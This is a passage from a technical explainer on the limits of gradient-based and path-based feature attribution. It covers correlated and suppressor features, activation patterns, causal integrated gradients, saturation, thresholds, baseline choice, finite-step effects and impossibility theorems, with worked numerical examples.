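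Across models, both methods scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on these proteins than on 200 of the proteins that Zhang and colleagues had used. The categorical Jacobian scored 73.3% on those 200 in Thorstenson's evaluation, but this can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' 0.80 because Thorstenson defined contacts more strictly. The newer proteins may also be harder, so Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on how much of the earlier accuracy came from overlap with the training data.

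Attention weights are less convincing when there are no known answers for selecting the heads. In Thorstenson's experiments, the improvement came from using known contacts to choose the right heads. Song and colleagues combined FEAT's attention weights across layers into a matrix of column relationships, which they show for a single dataset, on students' knowledge, without a ground truth. They describe the relationships the matrix can capture as "directional". But attention weights are asymmetric by construction, because each position's weights add up to 1, so an asymmetric attention matrix is no evidence of a direction in the data.

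## What correlated inputs do to sensitivities

When a table's features are correlated, a feature's sensitivity can change from one training run to the next, and a feature unrelated to the target can have one of the largest sensitivities. The derivatives are exact in both cases. The problems arise because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, but few rows in a table with strongly correlated features differ in only one feature.

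### Equal predictions, different gradients

Suppose two instruments measure the same length, so that columns a and b are equal in every row, and the target is also equal to a. Three models fit this table perfectly:

| Model | Gradient | Prediction at a = 1, b = 1 | Prediction at a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 100a − 99b | (100, −99) | 1 | 100 |

The models disagree only where a and b differ, and the table has no such rows, so more data of this kind can't show which gradient is right. Computing derivatives only where the data are dense, as Scholbeck and colleagues suggest, doesn't help either, because the derivative with respect to a measures the effect of changing a while holding b fixed, and that change moves away from the data even from a typical row. The data do determine the sum of the two derivatives, which is the rate at which the prediction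 changes when a and b rise together. This sum is 1 in all three models.

The training procedure therefore determines how the sum is divided. A ridge penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss, gives each column a weight of 0.5, because that split has the smallest sum of squares. A lasso penalty, which adds the absolute weights instead, rules out 100a − 99b but is the same for a, b and any mixture with positive weights, so the result depends on the fitting algorithm.

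With no penalty, the random seed determines how gradient descent splits the weight between the two columns. Because the columns are identical, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts from weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3. Training that starts from −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8, which reverses the ranking of the features.

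Near-copies behave almost the same way. Suppose a has a standard deviation of 1, b is a plus measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the target is a plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model 100a − 99b now predicts very badly, but using b instead of a raises the mean squared error only from 1 to 1.01. With 100 rows, the standard error of each least-squares weight is about 1, while the standard error of their sum is about 0.1. Under gradient descent, the sum of the weights also converges about 400 times faster than their difference, so training may stop while the difference still depends on the starting weights.

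### What happens when researchers retrain a network

Several experiments have found this kind of instability in real networks, though none isolates correlation as the cause. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that gradient-based explanations differed between networks trained from different seeds, and that averaging a network's weights over training made the explanations more consistent. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that networks with the same architecture learned different features when only the seed, the order of the training rows or the dropout rate changed. Support vector machines, whose training problem has a single best solution, did not show this instability.

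*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used student data to test whether variation in feature importances comes from the explanation method or the model. For each course, five networks that differed only in their seed performed equally well, but their feature importances varied considerably. Changing the explanation method's seed while keeping the same network made much less difference.

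Gradients can stay nearly the same when a model is retrained, even if its inputs are strongly correlated. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found that on image benchmarks, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the random starting weights had little influence on the gradients after training.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class model, one can construct another that gives the same label at every point but has arbitrarily different gradients, except in a thin region around the decision boundary. This is possible because a label shows only which side of a threshold the score is on. Two smooth models that give the same probability at every point must have equal probability gradients. But if the table has duplicate columns, two models can give equal probabilities on every row and still have different gradients.

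Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that people who want to change a decision about them may get different advice depending on whether a tree-based or a linear model assessed them, even if both models classify them identically.

### Why the best classifier uses an uninformative feature

Retraining does not expose suppressor variables, because the best possible model uses them. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the effect exactly for a problem with two features. The class z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

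x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂.

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normal with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. They are independent of the class. Since x₂ contains only noise, it predicts the class no better than chance on its own.

Within each class, the two features have a joint normal distribution with the covariance matrix of the noise, Σ. The means are μ = (1, 0) for one class and −μ for the other, so the log densities are, up to the same constant,

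−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) and −½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the log odds. The terms that are quadratic in x cancel, which leaves

log odds = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

This is linear in x. Because μ = (1, 0), the weights are proportional to the first row of Σ⁻¹, which is in turn proportional to (s₂², −c s₁s₂). The ratio of the weights is therefore

w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂.

With a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio of x₂'s coefficient to x₁'s is −0.8 × √1.6 = −1.01. The log odds are 6.94x₁ − 7.03x₂, so the uninformative feature, x₂, has a sensitivity slightly larger in magnitude than x₁'s.

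The classifier uses x₂ to estimate η₁, the noise in x₁. The best linear estimate is 1.01x₂, and subtracting it from x₁ leaves z plus noise with a variance of 0.29 instead of 0.8. This raises the accuracy from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%, even though x₂ by itself contains no information about the class.

Putting the features on one scale reduces the suppressor's sensitivity but does not remove it. Per standard deviation, the sensitivities are 9.3 for x₁ and −5.0 for x₂. A suppressor can even rank above an informative feature. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, Wilming and colleagues found that the suppressor's weight was about twice that of the informative feature. They also showed that integrated gradients, permutation importance and the usual form of SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) assign importance to the suppressor.

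### Multiplying by the covariance

For a linear model, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features removes the suppressor. The variance of x₁ is 1.8, because the class adds 1 to the noise variance of 0.8. The variance of x₂ is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.506. With the weights scaled to (1, −1.012), the two results are

- for x₁: 1.8 × 1 + 0.506 × (−1.012) = 1.29
- for x₂: 0.506 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.012) = 0.

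Each result is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. It is zero for x₂ because x₂ is uncorrelated with both parts of the output, which are the class and the part of the noise that x₂ cannot predict. Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed this calculation in 2014 for models of brain activity and called the result an activation pattern.

The pattern measures something different from the gradient, so it is better to report both. The pattern can be nonzero for a feature that the model does not use. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model is f = x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, so both features get the same value. In a linear model, a feature with a large weight and a pattern value near zero is probably a suppressor, while one with zero weight and a large pattern value is correlated with something the model uses.

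The remedy can fail completely when the model is nonlinear. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with three independent normal variables p, q and r, where p and q have variance 1. The features are x₁ = p + r, x₂ = q − r and x₃ = r, and the class is the sign of pq. The best classifier takes the sign of f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals pq. Here x₃ is a suppressor that cancels r in the other two features.

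| Feature | Derivative of f | Mean-square sensitivity | Covariance with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | q | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | p | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ (suppressor) | p − q | 2 | 0 |

The suppressor has the largest mean-square sensitivity. Using the covariance removes the suppressor, but it also removes the two useful features, because each is associated with the class only in combination with the other.

The paper's solution, PatternLocal, approximates the model around a single row by a linear one and multiplies the linear model's weights by the covariance of the features across nearby rows. The suppressor's value is then proportional to w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = q − p + (p − q), which is zero, while x₁ and x₂ keep non-zero values. This requires p, q and r to stay uncorrelated across the nearby rows. The neighbourhood also has to be large enough, because in a very small round region the features are hardly correlated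 and multiplying by their covariance changes almost nothing.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested how well such corrections work on nonlinear problems. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and trained three types of classifier to tell the images apart. Two methods that extend activation patterns to neural networks did well on the linear problem but worse on most of the nonlinear ones, especially when the blocks moved and rotated. When each image contained both shapes and the class depended on whether their signs matched, these methods did best, apparently because they reproduce the whole fixed pattern. Smoothing the background, which correlates neighbouring pixels, increased the importance that most of the 16 methods wrongly gave to background pixels. Clark and colleagues also found that classifiers with similar accuracy could have very different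 explanations.

### The dispute over what counts as correct

The exact derivation came after an experiment first published in 2022. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 64-pixel images. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so the upper-right pixels were useful only for cancelling the distractor in the upper left. The classifiers were linear and were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong.

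Gradients, SHAP, permutation importance and several other methods gave substantial importance to the upper right, and some gave it more than the lower left, which contained only signal. Scores for separating relevant from irrelevant pixels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, levelled off near 0.6 for permutation importance and LIME (which fits a linear model around one row) and approached 1 for activation patterns. The test suited activation patterns because the data were linear and a pixel counted as relevant if it was associated with the class, which is what an activation pattern estimates.

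Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue more broadly that researchers usually invent an explanation algorithm without defining what a correct explanation would be, so the problem ends up being whatever the algorithm solves. They want researchers to first find out what users need to know and state it as a formal requirement, then design a method to meet it and test the method on data with known answers. One requirement they propose is that a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target.

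They give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model corrects each patient's blood pressure for age, so its prediction is sensitive to age. A doctor might conclude that age is a risk factor, or might reject the model because age is known to be unrelated to the disease. Removing age and measuring the loss of accuracy would not show that age is unrelated to the disease, because the model does get worse without it.

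The model does use age. If a clerk enters 80 instead of 50, the predicted risk will change, and the gradient correctly shows by how much. The gradient can also be right about the data when we compare patients with the same blood pressure. Among them, older patients are less likely to have the disease, because more of their blood pressure is due to age. (A non-zero partial correlation between uncorrelated columns, as in the previous section, arises in the same way.) But the gradient does not show that age is associated with the disease across all patients.

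Wilming and colleagues distinguish a feature's influence on a model's decision from its association with the target in their benchmark paper. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused features needs to know their influence. Their argument is strongest for other uses, such as finding new risk factors or checking a model against medical knowledge. In hiring, a non-zero weight on sex gives the same gradient whether the model discriminates or is correcting another feature for a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with job performance.

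The proposed requirement is too narrow if taken literally. In the pq example, it would rule out calling either x₁ or x₂ important, because neither is associated with the class by itself. Clark and colleagues use a wider version that also admits features the data's designer has linked to the target. This works for simulations, but an analyst with an ordinary table doesn't know how the data were constructed.

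### Partial and total derivatives

A feature may also be correlated with another because it causes it, as when better-paid mechanics finished their repairs sooner in the first section. The total derivative includes such indirect effects. Suppose f = a + 2b and, in the world, b = 0.5a plus independent noise. The partial derivative with respect to a is 1, and the total derivative is

df/da = ∂f/∂a + (∂f/∂b)(db/da) = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

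The partial derivative is the right one for a data-entry error, which changes only one number. Predicting how a person's score will change after a real change in *a* requires the total derivative.

Calculating it requires knowing which feature causes which. Let a and b both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If they are normally distributed, all three of these structures produce the same data:

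| Causal structure | Total derivative for a | Total derivative for b |
|---|---|---|
| a causes b | 2 | 2 |
| b causes a | 1 | 2.5 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 1 | 2 |

The covariance can't replace this knowledge. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix and dividing by the variance of a gives 2 in all three cases. The result is the slope of the average prediction against a across rows, whether or not a causes b.

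For a suppressor, the total derivative can be zero. Haufe and colleagues give the example x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of the target y. The model f = x₁ + x₂ then recovers y exactly. Its partial derivative with respect to x₂ is 1, but a real rise in x₂ lowers x₁ by the same amount and leaves the prediction unchanged. They therefore question whether such a model "uses" x₂ at all, although the value in the x₂ column does enter the calculation.

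### Causal Integrated Gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses total derivatives in integrated gradients, which sums derivatives along a path from a baseline to the explained row. The user supplies a causal graph of the features. A simple additional model learns to predict each feature from its direct causes, and its derivatives measure how much the feature changes when a cause changes. The method then divides each feature's share of the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the features that feature affects.

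In the example f = a + 2b, the prediction for a row with a = 2 and b = 3 is 8. With a baseline of zero, ordinary integrated gradients gives 2 to a and 6 to b. But a accounts for 0.5 × 2 = 1 of the value of b, and the other 2 comes from b's own noise. The causal version therefore moves 2 × 1 = 2 from b to a, so each feature gets 4. The shares still add up to 8, and the share of a equals its total derivative times its value.

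Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on simulated tables with 100 to 1,000 features, where they could calculate how the model's output would respond to changing each feature. For features with no causes among the other columns, the method ranked the effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values, an earlier method that also uses a causal graph, ranked them nearly as well but took hours instead of minutes. Ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The causal methods used the simulation's true equations, but replacing these with learned ones made little difference.

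The next test used simulated gene activity, with more than 2,000 genes and a known network of regulation. The task was to find the regulatory genes that drove the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, the method scored 97.8 with the true network. Michiels and colleagues then introduced errors into the links among those driving genes:

| Share of links changed | Links removed | Links reversed | False links added |
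|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

False links did little harm, probably because the additional model learned weights close to zero for them. Reversed links did the most harm, which is a concern because the direction of links is the hardest part of a causal graph to learn from data.

A method that receives the answer as part of its input might score well just by copying it. Michiels and colleagues checked for this by examining cells from six stages of the simulation. The network was the same for every cell, but different genes drove each stage. The method ranked the right genes highly in all six stages, while ordinary integrated gradients did so in none.

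The true network was unknown for real cells exposed to interferon, a protein that triggers immune defences, so the method used links from a database. It ranked genes that regulate the response higher than ordinary integrated gradients did. But it was worse at finding genes whose activity had changed, which made up between 34% and 52% of its top ten for each type of cell, compared with 94% or more for ordinary integrated gradients. The method's ranking can help find causes of the response, while the ordinary ranking can help find signs of it.

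Michiels and colleagues say that the method is true to the data rather than the model and is not meant for debugging. It can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature affects one the model does use. It also assumes the graph includes all common causes. When one is missing, the method counts its influence as part of the affected feature's direct effect.

### Symptoms and responses

Large sensitivities of opposite sign on two strongly correlated columns, like the 100 and −99 above, may mean the model relies on small differences between them. This can be a mistake or a legitimate correction for noise, and retraining helps to tell which. If the sensitivities came from chance, they will change between runs while the accuracy stays the same. If one column is a useful suppressor, they will stay similar, and removing that column will reduce accuracy on new rows.

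Retraining should vary more than the random seed. A ridge penalty gives two identical columns equal weights on every run, so agreement between runs can reflect the penalty instead of the data. Refitting on resampled rows, with a different penalty, and with another type of model tests whether the sensitivities depend on those choices. It makes sense to compare only models that predict about equally well, and to report the range of each feature's sensitivity along with its average. Averaging the models makes the sensitivities more stable but doesn't show that they are right.

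If the sensitivities of correlated columns keep changing, the analyst can report the columns as a group. To do this, the analyst multiplies each derivative by its column's standard deviation, reverses the sign for columns that are negatively correlated with the rest of the group, adds the results within each row, and then averages over rows. For two columns a and b that each have a standard deviation of 1, the group sensitivity is 1 for each of the models a, b and 100a − 99b. Adding absolute values instead would give 1, 1 and 199. The group sensitivity does not show which column matters, though the data may not be enough to determine that when the columns are nearly identical.

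A more general option is to take derivatives along the directions in which the data vary. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix provide such directions, and the derivative along a direction v of length 1 is the dot product of v with the gradient. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the data in that direction shows how much the prediction changes over a typical distance. Suppose two near-copies both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.995, so that their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. The main direction then raises both columns equally, and the other raises one while lowering the other by the same amount:

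| Model | Both columns rise together | a rises and b falls |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| b | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| 100a − 99b | 1.0 | 10 |

Models a and b now look almost the same, as they should, even though their gradients have nothing in common. The third model stands out because it responds strongly to differences that are mostly measurement error.

Low variance alone is not a good reason to drop a direction. If x₁ is the class plus noise with a variance of 100, and x₂ is the same noise, the main direction has a variance of about 200 and the other has a variance of 0.5. But the difference x₁ − x₂, which lies almost entirely in the second direction, identifies the class perfectly.

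## Saturation, thresholds and rough functions

A derivative describes how a prediction responds to an infinitely small change in one feature. Most questions about a model concern larger changes, such as losing ten kilograms or earning 5,000 dollars more. An exact derivative can be a poor guide to the effects of these changes, even when the features are independent and the model predicts well. It can be zero for a feature that matters, or very large for one that hardly does.

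### Saturation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then saturates, staying at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. In a table where x is above 1 in nine rows out of ten and between 0 and 1 in the rest, the mean absolute sensitivity is only 0.1, although x alone determines every prediction.

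A classifier's probabilities saturate near 0 and 1, so uncertain rows can dominate an average of the probabilities' derivatives. Each derivative contains the factor p(1 − p), which is about 13 times smaller at p = 0.98 than at p = 0.5. Suppose that in 90 rows with p = 0.98 the log odds rise by 1 per unit of a and don't depend on b, while in the other ten rows, with p = 0.5, they rise by 1 per unit of b and don't depend on a. The mean absolute sensitivity of the probability is 0.018 for a and 0.025 for b, so b ranks higher although it affects only a tenth of the rows. The mean squared sensitivity is 18 times as large for b as for a.

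Differentiating the log odds removes this effect, but a network can also saturate before its last step. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave a 22-layer image classifier 30 photographs, multiplying every pixel by a factor that rose from 0 to 1. The score of the top class levelled off for every photograph, in most cases at a factor of about 0.2. The scores before the softmax and the activity of the inner layers levelled off too. For a photograph of a camera, the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blanking out those areas raised the score from 0.994 to 0.997, so the classification did not depend on them.

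Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well. If so, better training does not prevent saturation. Some of the flatness in their experiment may be desirable, because a network should still recognize a camera when the photograph is dimmed. Tabular data has no equivalent of dimming, so tabular networks may saturate less.

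### Rough functions

The opposite error occurs when a model has small, fast wiggles. Take f = a + 0.1 sin(50b), where a and b are independent and standard normal. The derivative with respect to a is 1. The derivative with respect to b is 5 cos(50b), whose mean square is 25/2 = 12.5. By mean square, b is 12.5 times as important as a. But the sine term never moves the prediction by more than 0.1 from a, and its variance is 0.005, so b explains only 0.5% of the variance of the output. (The upper bound on b's Sobol' index is 12.4, which is valid and useless.)

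If the true target is a, this model explains 99.5% of the target's variance, with a typical error of 0.07. Its derivative with respect to b should be zero but is typically off by 3.5. In general, an error of the form ε sin(kx) has size ε and a slope of up to εk. A small ε does not limit the slope, because k can be arbitrarily large. *Estimating the Jacobian matrix of an unknown multivariate function from sample values* (2022) uses such waves to show that a sequence of functions can converge to the right one while their derivatives do not converge.

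The reverse does hold for many distributions. If a model's derivatives are nearly right, its predictions are also nearly right, apart from a constant shift. This follows from the Poincaré inequality in the section on averaging.

Overfitting is one source of wiggles. If two training rows are 0.01 apart in x and their noise is +0.1 and −0.1, a network that fits both exactly has a slope of magnitude about 20 between them. Good predictions can come with poor derivatives even without overfitting, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) found in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* for a network that forecasts a simplified model of convection. Similarly, Jagtap (2026) points out in *The limits of exactness* that when a network is trained to satisfy physical equations, exact slopes at the sampled points do not stop a learned density from falling below zero between them.

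The signed mean is less vulnerable to wiggles than the other averages. For independent standard normal features, integration by parts shows that the mean derivative with respect to b equals the mean of b × f, which contains no derivatives. A typical prediction error of 0.07 can therefore change the signed mean by at most 0.07. The mean absolute value and the mean square have no such limit. An estimate of the signed mean from 1,000 rows also has a standard error of 0.11, because the individual derivatives vary so much.

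Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. They prove that the gradient at a row is not informative if we know only that the model is differentiable and stays close to some linear function. This is because any function in the set can be altered in a tiny neighbourhood of the row to match that gradient, without changing its predictions elsewhere. The same alteration works at any finite number of rows, so collecting gradients over a whole table is not informative either.

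Gradients become informative if the model's slopes are limited both in size and in how fast they change. Limiting their size alone is not enough. If a slope changes by at most β per unit of the feature, the linear prediction for a step of h is wrong by at most βh²/2. In the example, β is 250 for b, so the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only for steps shorter than 0.03. With β = 1, the same guarantee would hold for steps of up to 0.45.

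Günther and colleagues also show that a gradient is informative for a model with bounded slopes if it comes with a guaranteed limit on how fast it changes within a stated distance. An analyst can estimate that limit by comparing gradients at nearby points, but a finite number of comparisons cannot guarantee it. The theorems cover the worst function in a set, and a trained network may be much smoother.

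There are two common ways to deal with wiggles. The first, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the row. In the example, averaging over 100 copies with noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduces the typical derivative for b from 3.5 to about 0.35. The second is to train the model on derivatives as well as values. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) did this for networks that approximate physical simulations, and their derivatives were more accurate in every case than those of networks trained on values alone. But this method requires the true derivatives, which can come from a simulator but aren't available in an ordinary table.

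### Thresholds between the rows

A smooth or piecewise linear network can contain a near-threshold that doesn't show up in the derivative at any sample point. Suppose a network predicts a risk of 0.2 below age 49.5 and 0.7 above it, and the two levels are joined by a ramp 0.01 years (less than four days) wide. The slope is 50 on the ramp and zero everywhere else.

If ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, the mean derivative over the population is 0.5/60, or 0.008. A sample of 1,000 rows has an 85% chance of containing nobody on the ramp, in which case every derivative is zero. If it contains one such person, the sample mean is 0.05, six times the population value. If the table records age in whole years, no row can fall on the ramp, however many rows are collected.

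The problem is harder to notice in such a network than in a tree, because the network's derivatives with respect to other features may look normal. A table of sensitivities then shows age as irrelevant even though it changes the predicted risk by 50 percentage points.

### Adding up the derivatives along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Integrated Hessians extends, deals with saturation by using derivatives from the whole path between a baseline row x′ and the explained row x. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced it, define the score for feature i as

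IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

For f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the path is 2t as t goes from 0 to 1. The derivative of f is 1 while t is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its integral over t is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

In practice, a sum over points on the path replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough, but even 300 can be too few for a narrow threshold. Between ages 40 and 60, 300 points are 0.067 years apart, so they will probably all miss the ramp and give a score of 0 instead of 0.5. If one point lands on the ramp, the score is 3.3. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) reveals both errors and requires only two predictions.

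Using more points does not help with tree ensembles, because the derivative is zero along almost the whole path. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to models that combine trees with neural networks, which lenders use for credit decisions. The extended method adds up the jumps in the prediction as well as the slopes. If the path crosses a threshold in one feature, the method attributes the whole jump to that feature.

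Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the choice of a straight path. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and a row of (1, 3), x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along that path, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1. The Shapley method changes one feature at a time and gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

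### Choosing a baseline

The score depends on the baseline as well as on the row. In the first example, the score for x = 2 is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1.5. All three are correct, because each explains the difference from its own baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image. Tabular data rarely has such a neutral row, and a patient with the average value of every feature may not resemble any real patient. Higgs and colleagues warn that the path may pass through unrealistic states even when both endpoints are realistic. Derivatives taken there describe the model where it had no training data.

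The choice of baseline can have a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested how well attribution scores identify the pixels that matter for an image classifier's predictions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with a black image as the baseline and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the original.

A common remedy is Expected Gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that this makes the result depend less on any one baseline. Janizek and colleagues likewise average over several training rows when no single baseline is suitable. The averaged scores add up to the difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction over the baselines.

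However, averaging can bring the original problem back. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in the saturated example, the average prediction is 0.95, so the averaged score at x = 2 is only 0.05. That score correctly reflects how little the row's prediction differs from a typical one, but an analyst who wants to know what would happen if x fell to zero needs the single baseline of 0.

### Steps of a realistic size

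Changing the feature by a realistic amount and running the model again is often simpler. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend replacing derivatives with the resulting change in the prediction, f(x_j + h, other features) − f(x). They argue that people already read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change, so it is better to calculate that effect exactly.

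The table compares the linear prediction, which is the derivative times the step, with the actual response. In the last row, the classifier starts at log odds of 3.9, a probability of 0.98, and the step lowers the log odds by 4.

| Model and step | Linear prediction | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x), x from 2 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a + 0.1 sin(50b), a from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + 0.1 sin(50b), b from 0 to 1 | 5 | −0.03 |
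| Risk with a threshold at 49.5, age from 45 to 55 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Classifier at p = 0.98 | −0.08 | −0.51 |

The step size should match the question. For body weight it might be one kilogram, or ten for a weight-loss programme. If no particular change is of interest, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest a standard deviation or a fraction of the interquartile range. Both directions are worth trying, because in the saturated example raising x from 2 has no effect while lowering it to 0 has a large one.

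Longer steps are more likely to end outside the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, with a target of x² plus noise, and raised x by 1 in every row. For rows with x above 4, the step ended outside the training range and the responses became erratic. They recommend shortening such steps and leaving out rows that were already outside the data. They also allow several features to change together, because a step in one feature can create an unrealistic combination with the others.

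A finite-step response does not show what happens along the way. A prediction that rises and then falls back gives a response of zero. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a measure of how straight the path is:

1 − (mean squared distance from the straight line between the endpoints) / (variance of the prediction along the path).

A value of 1 means the prediction follows the line exactly, so half the step has half the effect. A value below zero means the line describes the path worse than a constant would. The saturated example scores 0.2 for the step from 0 to 2, and the step in b scores just below zero.

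Averages of finite-step responses, like averages of derivatives, can hide differences between rows. Using data on housing in Boston, Scholbeck and colleagues calculated how much a model's predicted house price for each district changed when they added one room to the district's average home. The mean change was 5,430 dollars, and the standard deviation was 68% of the mean. They then used a decision tree to group districts with similar changes. In a group of 113 districts with smaller homes and few poor residents, the mean was 6,790 dollars and the standard deviation was 31% of the mean. The predictions in this group also followed a nearly straight path as the room was added, with an average score of 0.93.

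Derivatives are still useful for wide tables and for models whose slopes change slowly, despite the advice to abandon them, because one backward pass covers every feature. But testing only the features with large derivatives is risky, because it would miss saturated features and thresholds. Testing all 100 features in a table of 1,000 rows, with a step in each direction, takes about 200,000 predictions, which is manageable for a small network.

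### What an attribution cannot settle

Path methods avoid some failures of derivatives, but they can't replace a direct test either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Complete means the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

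The theorems apply to any set of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. They do not apply to linear models, where the scores reveal the coefficients. The theorems also require the baseline to include values outside the range of changes the user asks about.

Three models of one feature show the main idea. The row is x = 2 and the baseline is 0.

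| Model | Score for x | Prediction at x = 2 | Prediction at x = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

By completeness, the score is f(2) − f(0), which is 1 in every case. Yet raising x increases the first prediction, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Conversely, two models can be identical near x = 2 and have different scores because they differ at 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the row and any score, the set contains a model with both. A user who knows nothing about the model except the score therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether the prediction would rise, fall or stay the same.

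Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used scores in this way, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. Defenders of these methods could reply that a score explains the difference from the baseline and was never meant to predict the effect of a new change. The theorems do not contradict this interpretation, but this interpretation rules out many of the uses that make the scores attractive.

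The theorems do not cover the derivative because it is not complete. It shows whether the output responds to a small enough change, although how small depends on the model. For larger changes, it fails in the ways described above.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because a guarantee about the worst model in a large set might matter little for typical models. One result covers simple polynomials such as f = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the derivative is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. The derivative and the score therefore have opposite signs for about 31% of models.

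Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten small ReLU networks on each of five ordinary tables, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish. For 20 test rows, they moved each numeric feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range to check whether its attribution scores could predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables but no better than chance on others. The researchers suspect that the successes came from networks that had learned fairly simple functions.

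These theorems do not cover tree ensembles because tree ensembles cannot represent sloping lines. Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for trees, using their own definition of "informative". Under that definition, SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth but are informative about shallow trees if the comparison uses enough data points.

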